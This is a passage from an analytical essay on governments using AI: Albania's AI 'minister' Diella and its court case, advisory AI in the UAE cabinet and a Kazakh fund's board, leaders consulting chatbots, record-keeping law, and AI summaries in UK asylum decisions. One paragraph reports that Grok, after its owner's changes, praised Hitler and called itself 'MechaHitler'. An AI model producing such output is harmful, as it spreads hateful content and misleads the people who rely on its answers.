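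Rama also cited figures showing that Albanian procurement had improved. Negotiated procedures without prior publication, which involve no open competition, fell from 31 per cent of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025 contracts with only one bid made up 23 per cent of the total in Albania, against 32.3 per cent in the EU. The government chose these figures, and a tender with three bidders can still be rigged. But they are evidence for ordinary legal reform rather than for an AI minister, since Diella had no role in procurement when the improvement took place.

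### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure, had given the prime minister responsibilities found in neither the constitution nor any statute, and had bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

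The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports. The judges did not rule on whether the decrees were constitutional because they held that they could not review them. The court gave three reasons for this in its announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints.

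The court may review normative acts, which lay down general rules. The passages about Diella were not normative because they concerned one person, the prime minister, and created no powers or structures by themselves. The court may also settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. It accepted that such a dispute can exist even if the institutions concerned deny it, but the 39 members were neither a party to one nor directly harmed by one. The court may also examine whether holders of constitutional offices were eligible for them, but the judges found that Diella did not hold such an office, whatever the decrees called it.

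Because the decrees gave Diella no ministerial powers, the court had no need to examine whether an AI system was eligible to be a minister, and the title survived. If the decrees had granted those powers, the court could have considered the question, and it is hard to see how it could have found Diella eligible. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional.

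The court's full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of the virtual minister, Diella, as an inanimate program without legal capacity or rights of its own. It is not a ministry either, since it has no organisation, no separate assets and no legal responsibility for what it does. The judges called Diella an instrument for processing data in public procurement. They may have been describing its purpose rather than its current work, since Rama spoke eight days later of a system still to be built.

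The most important passage for later cases is the court's general statement that using AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, in Albanian Daily News's English version. The court based this on the rule of law. Suppose Diella one day scores the bids and firm A loses the ambulance contract by less than a point. The ministry could not defend the award by arguing that Diella had the power to make it. On the court's view, Diella can have no such power, so an official must have made the decision.

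The principle doesn't help firm A prove that the official failed to do so, because it concerns who holds a power, and de facto delegation doesn't change who holds it. Firm A would still need the kind of evidence that the Australian judges had about the minister with 700 pages to read, such as how long the official spent on the file and whether they ever changed a score.

The court's reasoning also means that the constitutional rules on incompatible functions do not apply to Diella, since it is not an office-holder. This is sensible as far as it goes, because software has no relatives who could profit from its decisions. However, the people who write its instructions may have such relatives, and they were not appointed as ministers.

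### The agency behind the title

Those people worked for the National Agency for Information Society, which is under criminal investigation. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE on Diella's first anniversary, describes an inquiry into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds an allegation of cooperation with a criminal group.

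These allegations about the agency's contracts bear on the claim that an algorithm takes corruption out of procurement, though they are not evidence that Diella manipulated anything. It could hardly have done so without a role in tenders. To rig one ambulance contract in the old system, a person had to bribe someone working on that contract. In a central system, the person who sets a default delivery time or the weight of a quality score could affect hundreds of contracts at once. But a central system is also easier to audit, provided it logs every change to its instructions and someone outside the agency reads the logs. Dependence on an outside supplier adds another problem, since OpenAI could change the underlying model and alter the scores without anyone in Tirana being involved.

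Some critics go further and argue that deception was the purpose. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's group in parliament, called Diella a virtual façade for the government's thefts. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls it a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle funds. To prove this, critics would have to show what Rama and his colleagues intended. An investigation of the agency doesn't show that, and neither does Diella's lack of results, because governments often announce technology long before it works even when they have no crime to hide.

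A weaker version of the argument needs no evidence about motives. For more than a year, anyone who believed the announcements would have thought that a machine was deciding Albania's tenders, or soon would be, while officials went on deciding them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this faux automation. A firm that lost a contract might then blame an algorithm and demand its source code, when it should have asked which official wrote the specification.

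The effect could reverse once the new system works. If Diella writes the specifications and scores the bids while the government still insists that humans decide, a losing firm will look for an official's reasons that may not exist. Diella's title would be the same before and after the change, and the firm could not use it in either period to work out whom to question.

The decree partly answers this by making Rama responsible for Diella's functioning, so members of parliament can ask him why the system set a bad ceiling. But the body that makes a purchase is responsible for the contract. If the ministry overpaid for its ambulances, it could blame Diella's ceiling, and Rama could reply that the ministry made the decision, as his government promised in November. The new procurement rules could prevent this by naming the official who adopts each specification and score.

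### An adviser in the Emirati cabinet

The UAE gave its AI system a more modest title, advisory member of the cabinet. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced in June 2025 that the National AI System would take up the role in January 2026. It would also be an advisory member of the Ministerial Development Council, which prepares business for the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Its tasks were to analyse decisions as ministers discussed them, give technical advice and make policies more effective.

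The word "advisory" fits the country's constitution, which requires ministers to be citizens and the cabinet to decide by a majority of its members. An AI system is not a citizen, so it could hardly be a full member without an amendment. As an adviser, it needs no more legal basis than an economist whom the ministers invite to speak.

Its legal position is therefore clearer than Diella's, but its influence is harder to assess. The constitution makes the cabinet's deliberations secret, so outsiders can read the cabinet's decisions but cannot see what the system recommended, whether ministers had already reached a view, or how often they disagreed with the system. Public accounts of the project come largely from the government that launched it, and they do not show that the system has changed a decision.

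The arrangement could still give the system considerable influence. An adviser that takes part in every meeting, on every subject, can affect more decisions than a minister who speaks mainly about transport. The system would also advise the council that prepares the cabinet's business, then the cabinet, and then the boards that carry out the decisions. If all three bodies receive the same analysis, three groups of people may appear to have confirmed any mistake in it. Hobbes's advice to hear counsellors one at a time is of little use when the same one speaks at every meeting.

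### A vote on a Kazakh board

Of the three systems, only Kazakhstan's SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) has a vote. Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in oil, uranium, railway and other companies, announced in October 2025 that SKAI had joined its board of directors as a voting member. Samruk-Kazyna reportedly supplied SKAI with the fund's internal rules and the board's past decisions.

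The legal basis for SKAI's vote is doubtful. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings) to sit on a board. The fund also has its own statute, and a special rule could in principle make an exception. Without one, the safest reading is that SKAI's vote is an opinion that the board has agreed to record as a vote. If a resolution passed only because of SKAI's vote, anyone with standing to challenge it could argue that it had failed.

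SKAI's vote would rarely be decisive. Suppose that it sits on a board with eight people, so that its vote decides the outcome only if they split four to four. If each of them independently supports a proposal nine times in ten, an even split happens in about 0.5 per cent of votes (70 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴), or roughly one in 220. Real directors talk to each other before they vote, which probably makes even splits rarer still.

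SKAI could influence a decision far more through the analysis directors read before the vote than through its own vote. If five directors change their minds after reading its analysis of a pipeline project the night before, SKAI has settled the outcome, even though the minutes may record a unanimous decision in which its vote made no difference. SKAI could have done this as an adviser, without having a vote. The fund has not shown publicly that this has happened, and counting SKAI's votes would not reveal it. It would be better to record each director's view before and after reading the analysis.

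The four questions give different answers for the three systems:

| | Diella | UAE National AI System | SKAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal position** | Title of minister | Advisory member of the cabinet | Board member with a reported vote |
| **Power** | Rama and the bodies that buy; Diella has none | The ministers | The human directors; the legal force of SKAI's vote is doubtful |
| **Judgement** | Officials', as far as anyone knows | Not public | Not public |
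| **Departure** | Depends on the rules of a system still to be built | Ministers are free to disagree; whether they do is secret | Directors can outvote it; whether its analysis sways them is unknown |
| **Answerability** | Rama for the system, the purchasing body for the contract | Ministers, to the president and the Supreme Council of rulers | Directors, to the government as shareholder |

Diella has the highest title of the three but is not known to have influenced any contract. SKAI's vote, if it counts at all, would rarely change a result. The Emirati system has no minister's title or vote, but it may have the best opportunity to influence decisions because ministers are supposed to hear from it while they are still deciding. Ministers elsewhere can get the same kind of help from a chatbot on their phones, without a decree or an announcement.

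## Heads of government and ministers who consult chatbots

In December 2025 President Donald Trump met Elon Musk in the Oval Office and spent hours asking questions of Grok, Musk's chatbot. The public learned of this only in October 2026, when TIME magazine reported it, citing an unnamed official who had been present (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). Most chatbot use by political leaders is equally hard for outsiders to see, because a chatbot holds no official position and nobody has to disclose that they consulted one.

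Trump asked Grok about his presidency and his legacy. While American forces were attacking Venezuelan boats, he reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces captured him on 3 January 2026. After Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated, Trump reportedly thought Grok was "ingenious". The celebrations were weak evidence for that view, because he had asked about people in Venezuela, not exiles.

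### Reported use and proven effect

Later coverage went further than the official, who had described a question and an answer. A day after TIME's report, Euronews ran the headline *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026). By the end of the month, Kimmins (2026) wrote in *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* that reporting had suggested the sessions inspired the operation. But these accounts all depend on TIME's report, so they do not corroborate it. As the news agency AFP noted in The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

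The timing makes a large effect less likely. General Dan Caine, the most senior American military officer, said after the raid that it followed months of planning and rehearsal. But the military can plan a raid before the president decides to order it. If Trump's last doubt was whether Venezuelans would resist, a confident forecast could have removed it. An investigator would need to know whether he made up his mind before the forecast came.

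The exact prompts would also help the investigator. Someone who asks "How would Venezuelans react?" is requesting a forecast and keeps the decision, while someone who asks "Should I do it?" is requesting a recommendation. What the intelligence agencies had told Trump would matter too. If they had made the same forecast, Grok's answer probably changed little. If they had warned of mass resistance and he had preferred Grok's view without asking why the two differed, he would have deferred to Grok at least on the facts. The investigator would also look for answers that Trump rejected. A conversation lasting hours probably included some, but the official's account, as reported, mentions none.

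### What the lawmakers asked for

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had really been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. They told him that he and his staff must preserve any prompts they had submitted in the course of those duties to Grok or other chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, along with the answers (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026).

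They requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026), they wanted to know how the White House stores these conversations, what it has agreed with the suppliers, and whether companies can train their models on what officials type. They also asked about safeguards for classified information and whether Trump had consulted Grok in front of outsiders such as Musk.

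One of their complaints was that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress before the raid. This complaint is about who had the power to authorise the raid. If the constitution required Congress's approval, Trump would have been just as wrong to act after consulting only his generals.

The lawmakers' argument about manipulation is more relevant to the quality of the advice. Musk had changed Grok to stop it giving "politically correct" answers, and in July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This is good evidence that an owner can change a chatbot's answers on political subjects, sometimes with unintended results, but it doesn't show that anyone had adjusted the answer about Venezuela. The lawmakers also pointed to Musk's business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, but those interests would have given him a reason to discourage the raid.

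A White House official told Politico that the White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law, but did not say what Trump had asked or whether the answers had influenced him. After the November elections gave the Democrats control of the House from January 2027, Raskin sent wider requests about records to federal agencies. News Made Clear's *Democrats ask Trump agencies to preserve records as White House disputes demands* (2026) reports that the White House disputed his authority to make them. As committee chairs, he and Garcia would be able to issue subpoenas.

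### A second opinion in Stockholm

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French service, if only for a second opinion. He said he asked them, for example, what others had done and whether "we should think the complete opposite".

The newspaper *Aftonbladet* accused Kristersson in an editorial of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued that a chatbot cannot give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and reflects the views of the people who built it. She also warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it, adding, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime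 minister used them to get a rough idea.

Dignum's remark about voting applies equally to civil servants and economists, who are also unelected. Her worry about overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because the prime minister can get into the habit of deferring to a chatbot without ever deciding to. Samuelsson's reply dealt mainly with leaks, but even a rough idea can influence a decision if it comes first and all later work adjusts it.

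Kristersson's examples, as he described them, are closer to advice than to deference. Asking whether to think the opposite implies that he already has a view and wants it challenged, much as Hobbes wanted rulers to test the grounds of what they heard. Using two companies' systems may also expose some errors, although models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. But this is his own account, and people who defer to a source seldom describe it that way. A few dated conversations, compared with the officials' papers on the same subjects, would be better evidence. They could show whether he consulted the chatbot before or after receiving the officials' advice, and whether he ever changed course because of what the chatbot said.

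If Kristersson did defer to a chatbot, the Swedish constitution limits the damage. Ministers make the government's formal decisions collectively, with at least five present, so he would still have had to persuade colleagues. Trump, by contrast, could order the raid on Venezuela without a cabinet vote.

### Peter Kyle's prompts

In Britain, the public has seen a minister's chatbot prompts. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in a January 2025 interview that he often talked to ChatGPT. *New Scientist* asked for his chat history under freedom of information law. His department refused at first because the history mixed personal and official use, but released the official part after the magazine narrowed its request. The magazine published the results in March 2025 and believed nobody had obtained a minister's chatbot records this way before.

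Kyle asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. It gave ten reasons, including a lack of government support. He also asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and it suggested *The Infinite Monkey Cage* and *The Naked Scientists*. He asked it to explain "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" as well. The department said his use of ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he routinely received from officials.

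The prompts support the department's account. Kyle did not use any of them to ask what he should decide under a statute, and a minister who looks up "quantum" before a meeting may question officials better. The prompt about small businesses is the most likely to have affected policy, since a minister will prefer an information campaign if he thinks firms lack awareness and grants if he thinks they lack money. Testing this would require comparing ChatGPT's ten reasons with what officials had already told Kyle and with what he later proposed, but even a close match would prove little because the reasons were commonplace.

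The release covered only what the department classed as official. A minister might ask the most revealing question about a policy on a personal account, in a conversation that began with holiday plans. Someone has to separate the official part from the rest, preferably someone who does not work for the minister.

### Feedback on a speech

In November 2026 a train passenger took photographs that appeared to show one of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's aides consulting ChatGPT on the way to Cardiff, where Burnham was to address Welsh Labour. The Mail on Sunday published the photographs and said the aide wanted ideas for making the speech more emotive. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* reports that the government replied that the aide had asked for comments on an existing draft, and that the speech did not include ChatGPT's suggestions. A spokesperson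 added that Burnham writes most of his own speeches, but did not say who wrote this draft.

According to the government, the draft came before ChatGPT's feedback, and Burnham's team discarded the suggestions. Unlike most claims about influence, this one would be fairly easy to check by comparing the draft, ChatGPT's answer and the speech as Burnham gave it. The comparison should cover structure as well as wording, because a speechwriter can take an idea without copying a sentence, for example by moving a story about a steelworker to the beginning.

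A speech to a party audience exercises no legal power, so there was no authority to delegate even if ChatGPT had written every line. Voters might still feel misled if the emotion in a speech came from a chatbot, but their complaint would be about sincerity. The case also shows little about how Downing Street uses AI for decisions, because an aide who ignores a suggestion about tone might follow one about which of three tax options to put before the prime minister.

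### Whether a prompt is an official record

Officials' formal submissions to a minister leave a file with a named author, but a chat leaves a record only if somebody keeps it, and users can usually delete a conversation in seconds. Raskin and Garcia based their demand on the Presidential Records Act, under which the United States owns the records of a president's official work. The act covers documentary material that the president or close staff create or receive in activities related to official duties. A typed question about capturing a foreign leader and the chatbot's answer both easily fit that definition.

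Some of the December conversation may be harder to classify. The act excludes purely private material, and Trump could argue that his questions about his legacy were private. If he spoke to Grok through Musk's phone, the only written copy might be in Musk's account. The act also requires staff to copy official messages on private accounts to an official account within 20 days. But Congress wrote that rule for emails and texts, and the act defines electronic messaging as communication "between individuals". A chatbot is not an individual, so a court might have to rely on the act's general definition.

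A larger difficulty is that the administration denies the act is valid. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department concluded in an opinion that the act was unconstitutional and that Trump need not comply with it. The next day, the White House Counsel's Office issued guidance making preservation voluntary. American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) describes the lawsuit that followed, in which the group is a plaintiff. On 20 May Judge John Bates ordered White House officials and other staff to keep preserving records while the case continued, and the administration appealed. Appeal judges pressed its lawyer on the limits of the president's authority over his work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

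The White House says it preserves "all required records", but the administration disputes that the act can require it to preserve any, which makes the statement less reassuring. In addition, American Oversight describes the order as naming officials and staff, whereas the reported conversation with Grok was the president's own.

Even when a president's records are preserved, the public can generally request them only from five years after the administration ends. A president can keep some categories closed for up to 12 years, including confidential advice between the president and "the President's advisers". Trump would have to argue that Grok was one of his advisers in order to withhold the Grok conversation on that ground.

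British law gives faster access because the Freedom of Information Act covers information that a public authority holds in any form, and Kyle's department treated his official chats as covered. A department can still withhold material about the development of policy if the public interest favours secrecy, so the most important prompts may be the hardest to obtain.

A reasonable argument against publishing every conversation is that a minister who expects to see "what is antimatter?" in a newspaper may stop asking such questions, and will then understand less. Governments could keep records of all official conversations but promptly release only those that contributed to a particular decision. If they keep no records, nobody can later check a minister's claim to have used the chatbot only for a second opinion.

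### What the rules allow

Irish government departments say that civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not use AI to generate answers to questions from the media or from TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament. The departments deny doing so (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*).

The ban protects ministers' explanations of what the government has done. If software wrote them, a TD could receive a fluent answer that no official had thought about. But a permitted tool's summary of a chemical works' file could still shape a decision, as long as an official wrote the parliamentary answer personally. The ban therefore helps with accountability more than with judgement. It is also hard to enforce, because a careful official can rewrite a machine's draft until nobody can recognise it.

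British officials may use AI even for draft submissions, but the government's guidance on generative AI forbids them to put classified or sensitive information into public chatbots, or anything that reveals what the government intends to do. The ban on revealing intentions makes it difficult to get a useful second opinion, because nobody can ask a chatbot whether to "think the complete opposite" of a policy without telling it what the policy is. A system run by the government would reduce this problem and make the conversations easier to keep.

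These rules mainly address civil servants. Ministers are more likely to have unrecorded conversations on their own phones, and they hold the powers that the law forbids them to give away. A sensible rule would require ministers to save any chatbot conversation that contributed to an official decision and send it to the private office, which could file it with the submission. Officials could then correct a mistake in the chatbot's answer before the minister acted on it.

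### The objection about unofficial advisers

Leaders have always consulted people without official positions. Woodrow Wilson relied on his friend Edward House for years. Nancy Reagan consulted an astrologer, Joan Quigley, about the timing of her husband's trips and public appearances, and the White House adjusted his schedule to follow her advice. Neither adviser was elected, and Quigley had no relevant expertise. On this view, a president who asks Grok about Venezuela is doing nothing new, and may be getting better information than Ronald Reagan's schedulers got from Quigley.

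The objection holds against several complaints. Secrecy, flattery and the lack of a mandate were familiar problems before chatbots existed. A private owner with interests in the outcome is not new either, since presidents have long had rich friends with such interests.

A president who takes advice from a friend in the steel business can allow for the friend's interest in tariffs. Trump knew that Musk owned Grok, but he had no practical way of telling which answers, if any, reflected Musk's preferences. If Woodrow Wilson's adviser Edward House changed his opinion, Wilson could ask him why, whereas a chatbot whose answers change after an update may not be able to explain the change.

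The number of people who consult the same adviser is also new. House advised one president at a time, but Kristersson, Kyle and Burnham's aide all used ChatGPT in three separate offices. If a change in the model made it more favourable to a particular policy, ministers in many countries could hear the same new argument in the same month and mistake their agreement with one another for independent confirmation. How much this matters depends on how far they defer to the model, which researchers have begun to measure by experiment.

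Congress could have summoned Quigley to testify, and she later wrote a book about her work for the Reagans. Nobody can question Grok in that way, but unlike a human confidant, a chatbot can produce an exact transcript. A committee that obtained the transcript would know what Trump had asked and what he had read, and could question the people who briefed him on Venezuela that month.

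## AI summaries in UK asylum decisions

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives its asylum caseworkers two AI tools. One summarises the claimant's interview, and the other answers questions about the claimant's country. Neither gives an opinion on whether to grant the claim, but they can still affect the outcome, because a caseworker may never consider a fact that a summary leaves out.

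### From the interview to the decision

An asylum claimant has a screening interview and then a longer one about why they fear going home. The Home Office usually records and transcribes the longer interview. A caseworker, who may not have conducted it, decides the claim in the home secretary's name, as the Carltona principle allows. The caseworker must decide whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that makes them fear persecution and, if so, whether persecution is reasonably likely on their return. A refused claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal judge. Three barristers describe this process in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion for Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation.

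After the long interview, the Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary for the caseworker. The Asylum Policy Search tool takes a typed question, searches the Home Office's notes on conditions in other countries, and writes an answer. Caseworkers use the search tool before the interview and when they write the decision. Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. All caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summarisation tool since April 2026.

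### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tried out both tools in 2024 and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Case summarisation | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworkers with the tool / without** | 60 / 15, then 45 / 15 | 50 / 30 |
| **Cases logged with the tool / without** | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| **Average time saved per case** | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
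| **Survey replies counted** | 26 | 39 |
| **Would keep using it** | 65 per cent | 54 per cent |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 per cent of the time caseworkers had spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Critics think this saving contradicts the Home Office's instruction to caseworkers to read everything. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

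That goes a little too far. People read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and some caseworkers called the summary a refresher. Forty-nine minutes is also about a minute a page for a 50-page transcript, far more time than the Australian minister in Carrascalao had. But caseworkers logged their own times, and someone who reads quickly because the case seems familiar may miss what the summary left out.

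The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample and upheld a similar proportion of those made with and without the summaries. However, specialists had already read every summary and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot shows little about what happens when a bad summary reaches a caseworker.

Twenty-three per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the 26 survey replies. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people can't easily notice the influence of something they never saw.

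### What happened after the rollout

Open Rights Group investigated the tools for six months, helped by two MPs who put written questions to ministers. Its report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), says the Home Office uses the tools in every asylum decision and does not tell claimants. The Home Office has certainly given both tools to every caseworker, but that doesn't establish how often each caseworker uses them.

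The group also reported that the summarisation tool's error rate was higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent failed a first assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Experts then reassessed 56 summaries and failed 30 of them, or 15 per cent of the whole sample.

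The pilot and the later checks applied different tests. According to a freedom of information reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if experts find it of no use for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. Experts also score relevance, including whether the most important facts are missing, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score. Some failed summaries may therefore be accurate but unhelpful, and a summary that omits a death threat could pass.

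Open Rights Group calculates that the experts checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries. It bases this on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months, which looks too high. Only 62,171 cases were awaiting a first decision in September 2025, and a minister said in an answer of 20 April, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries, the experts would have checked 1 per cent of them.

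If the Home Office chose its sample of 203 at random, the sample is large enough to be informative, and the true failure rate at the first assessment is probably between about 16 and 28 per cent. The pilot's main safeguard was that specialists read every summary before a caseworker did. That no longer happens, so the small share of summaries checked matters more, and most of the bad ones will reach caseworkers.

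The search tool now gets even less scrutiny. Anna Turley, the border security minister, confirmed in August that testing of the tool had stopped. The Home Office's evaluation had recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout, although ministers could argue that those stages were over after a year.

Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the system faster. Since April 2026, the average number of first decisions a month has been about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has risen by 29 per cent. Staffing or a change in the mix of cases could explain both, so these figures don't show that the tools slowed decisions, but they do make the 23 minutes saved weaker evidence of a faster system.

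### The Home Office's reply

Ministers and officials had answered most of these criticisms before the group published its findings. Turley's predecessor, Norris, told parliament in *Asylum* (2026) that caseworkers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim, and called it an aid to their work. Officials said they would not tell claimants about the tool because caseworkers must still review the full transcript. A monthly quality check covers whether caseworkers have read all the evidence, but not the summaries.

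The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". An audit's results may therefore become outdated quickly, but claimants whose cases come up during this period still get final decisions.

### A threat on page 31

Suppose a claimant took part in protests against a military government. The 50-page interview transcript mostly covers the protests, an arrest and two nights in a cell. On page 31, while explaining how a brother left the country, the claimant mentions that a militia commander phoned and threatened to kill them both if they came back. The interviewer moves on without asking about the threat.

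The tool's summary describes the protests, the arrest and the release accurately, but leaves out the telephone call. This mistake is plausible, since research the barristers cite shows that language models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and handle information in the middle poorly.

The caseworker, who did not conduct the interview, reads the summary and asks the search tool how the authorities treat ordinary protesters. The tool correctly answers that the authorities usually release them without charge. The caseworker doesn't ask about the militia because nothing in the summary suggests it, so the omission also limits the country information the caseworker sees. The caseworker then checks the transcript for the dates of the protests and the arrest, and passes over page 31.

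The refusal letter accepts that the claimant protested, spent two nights in a cell and is afraid to return. It does not mention the commander, and it concludes that persecution is not reasonably likely because the authorities released the claimant and have shown no interest since.

The caseworker exercised the home secretary's power to decide this claim, and made a real judgement that a protester whom the police have released can safely go home. That judgement may well have been right, but nobody assessed whether the commander's threat was credible. The tool's summary left the threat out without weighing it against other evidence, so the caseworker did not know about it. An audit of how often caseworkers overruled the tool would miss this omission, because the tool had made no recommendation.

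The caseworker could easily have departed from the summary, because page 31 was in the file. Whether they would have depends on how carefully people read a transcript after reading its summary. If the caseworker had noticed the threat and disbelieved it, the omission would have made no difference, and the letter should have given the reason.

The home secretary answers to parliament for the refusal, and the Home Office has to defend it on appeal. The claimant can get the transcript and, like the mining company in Peko-Wallsend, knows what the decision-maker should have considered. A judge could therefore correct the mistake. But a lawyer who doesn't know about the summary might assume the caseworker disbelieved the threat, and spend the hearing defending the claimant's honesty.

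### The legal arguments

The barristers' argument about relevant considerations fits this refusal best. They quote Lord Justice Sedley's statement in *Karanakaran* (2000) that people who decide asylum claims must "take everything material into account". In their view, the caseworker must properly consider each material fact, even if an AI tool has already processed it. The rulings on ministers' summaries support this view. A caseworker who uses the summary and still considers the whole transcript does nothing wrong. The barristers add that a refusal may be unlawful if an inaccurate summary leads to a material mistake of fact.

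They do not accuse caseworkers of delegating their decisions. They write in a footnote that, on current information, the caseworker seems to be using the tools as an aid, though this could change depending on how people use them. That fairly describes the formal position, but asylum claims depend heavily on their facts, and choosing which facts deserve attention is a large part of deciding them. A caseworker who leaves that choice to the summary has handed over part of the judgement, even if every conclusion in the letter is the caseworker's own.

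The argument for disclosure is that fairness entitles claimants to know how the Home Office is using AI on their claim and to see the summary. The Home Office could answer that claimants have never had a general right to read a caseworker's private notes. This is a good answer if caseworkers read the transcript, because claimants can already check it. But if caseworkers rely mainly on the summary, claimants can correct only the transcript, which the caseworkers barely used.

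Some of the data-protection arguments apply however carefully caseworkers read the file. A caseworker who properly considers the file provides meaningful human involvement, so the special rules on automated decisions may not apply. The Home Office must still keep personal data accurate, and people generally have a right to see and correct it. There is an exemption where this would harm immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how showing claimants a summary of their own words would do so.

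Other arguments concern the decision to introduce the tools. A public body must make reasonable enquiries before it acts, and the barristers think this required the Home Office to measure the tools' errors, their effect on decisions and any bias against particular groups. They also rely on the ban on torture and inhuman treatment in the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state must rigorously assess the risk of such treatment before it removes someone. They accept that a caseworker can use AI and still meet this standard, with proper safeguards and human review.

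A group campaigning against the use of AI in immigration decisions commissioned the opinion, which is not a court judgment. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presents the opinion as opening the way to legal challenges, but no court is known to have ruled on either tool.

In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the information commissioner decided that the Home Office could withhold information about the evaluation of the pilots from a freedom of information request. He applied exemptions that protect policy-making and information supplied in confidence. The decision does not settle what fairness requires the Home Office to tell a claimant about their own case.

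### Human caseworkers leave things out too

Caseworkers condensed long interviews before they had AI. They take notes, get tired and forget details, and the Home Office introduced the summaries partly to reduce this mental load. Reviewers in the pilot declined to uphold some decisions, but none of the reasons they gave concerned the tool. A claimant whose caseworker missed a detail without AI would be no better off than one whose AI summary omitted it.

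This objection defeats any argument that the tool must be perfect, but it does not show that the tool is better than a caseworker's own notes, because the published results do not compare the two. The Home Office could ask experts to mark the important facts in 200 transcripts, then count how many appear in caseworkers' notes and how many in the tool's summaries. If the notes missed twice as many facts as the summaries did, withdrawing the summaries could harm claimants.

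Even then, a caseworker who writes notes has read the transcript first, and may remember the telephone call when it becomes relevant. Someone who starts with a summary already has a view of what the case is about when they turn to the transcript. Caseworkers also have different habits, so they may make different mistakes, whereas the same model with the same instructions could miss threats mentioned in passing in thousands of interviews. That fault would be easier to correct once found, but outsiders can't easily look for it because the Home Office refuses to publish the instructions, citing security.

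The tool's designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. Adding them would help a caseworker check what the summary contains but would not reveal what it omits. The barristers suggest, for example, a tool that lists the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. Such an index could also miss page 31, but it would direct the caseworker to the claimant's own words rather than a summary of them. The Home Office could also show each summary to the claimant before deciding the claim. The claimant remembers the commander's call and would probably notice within minutes that it was missing.

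## A randomised trial of how far experts follow an AI agent

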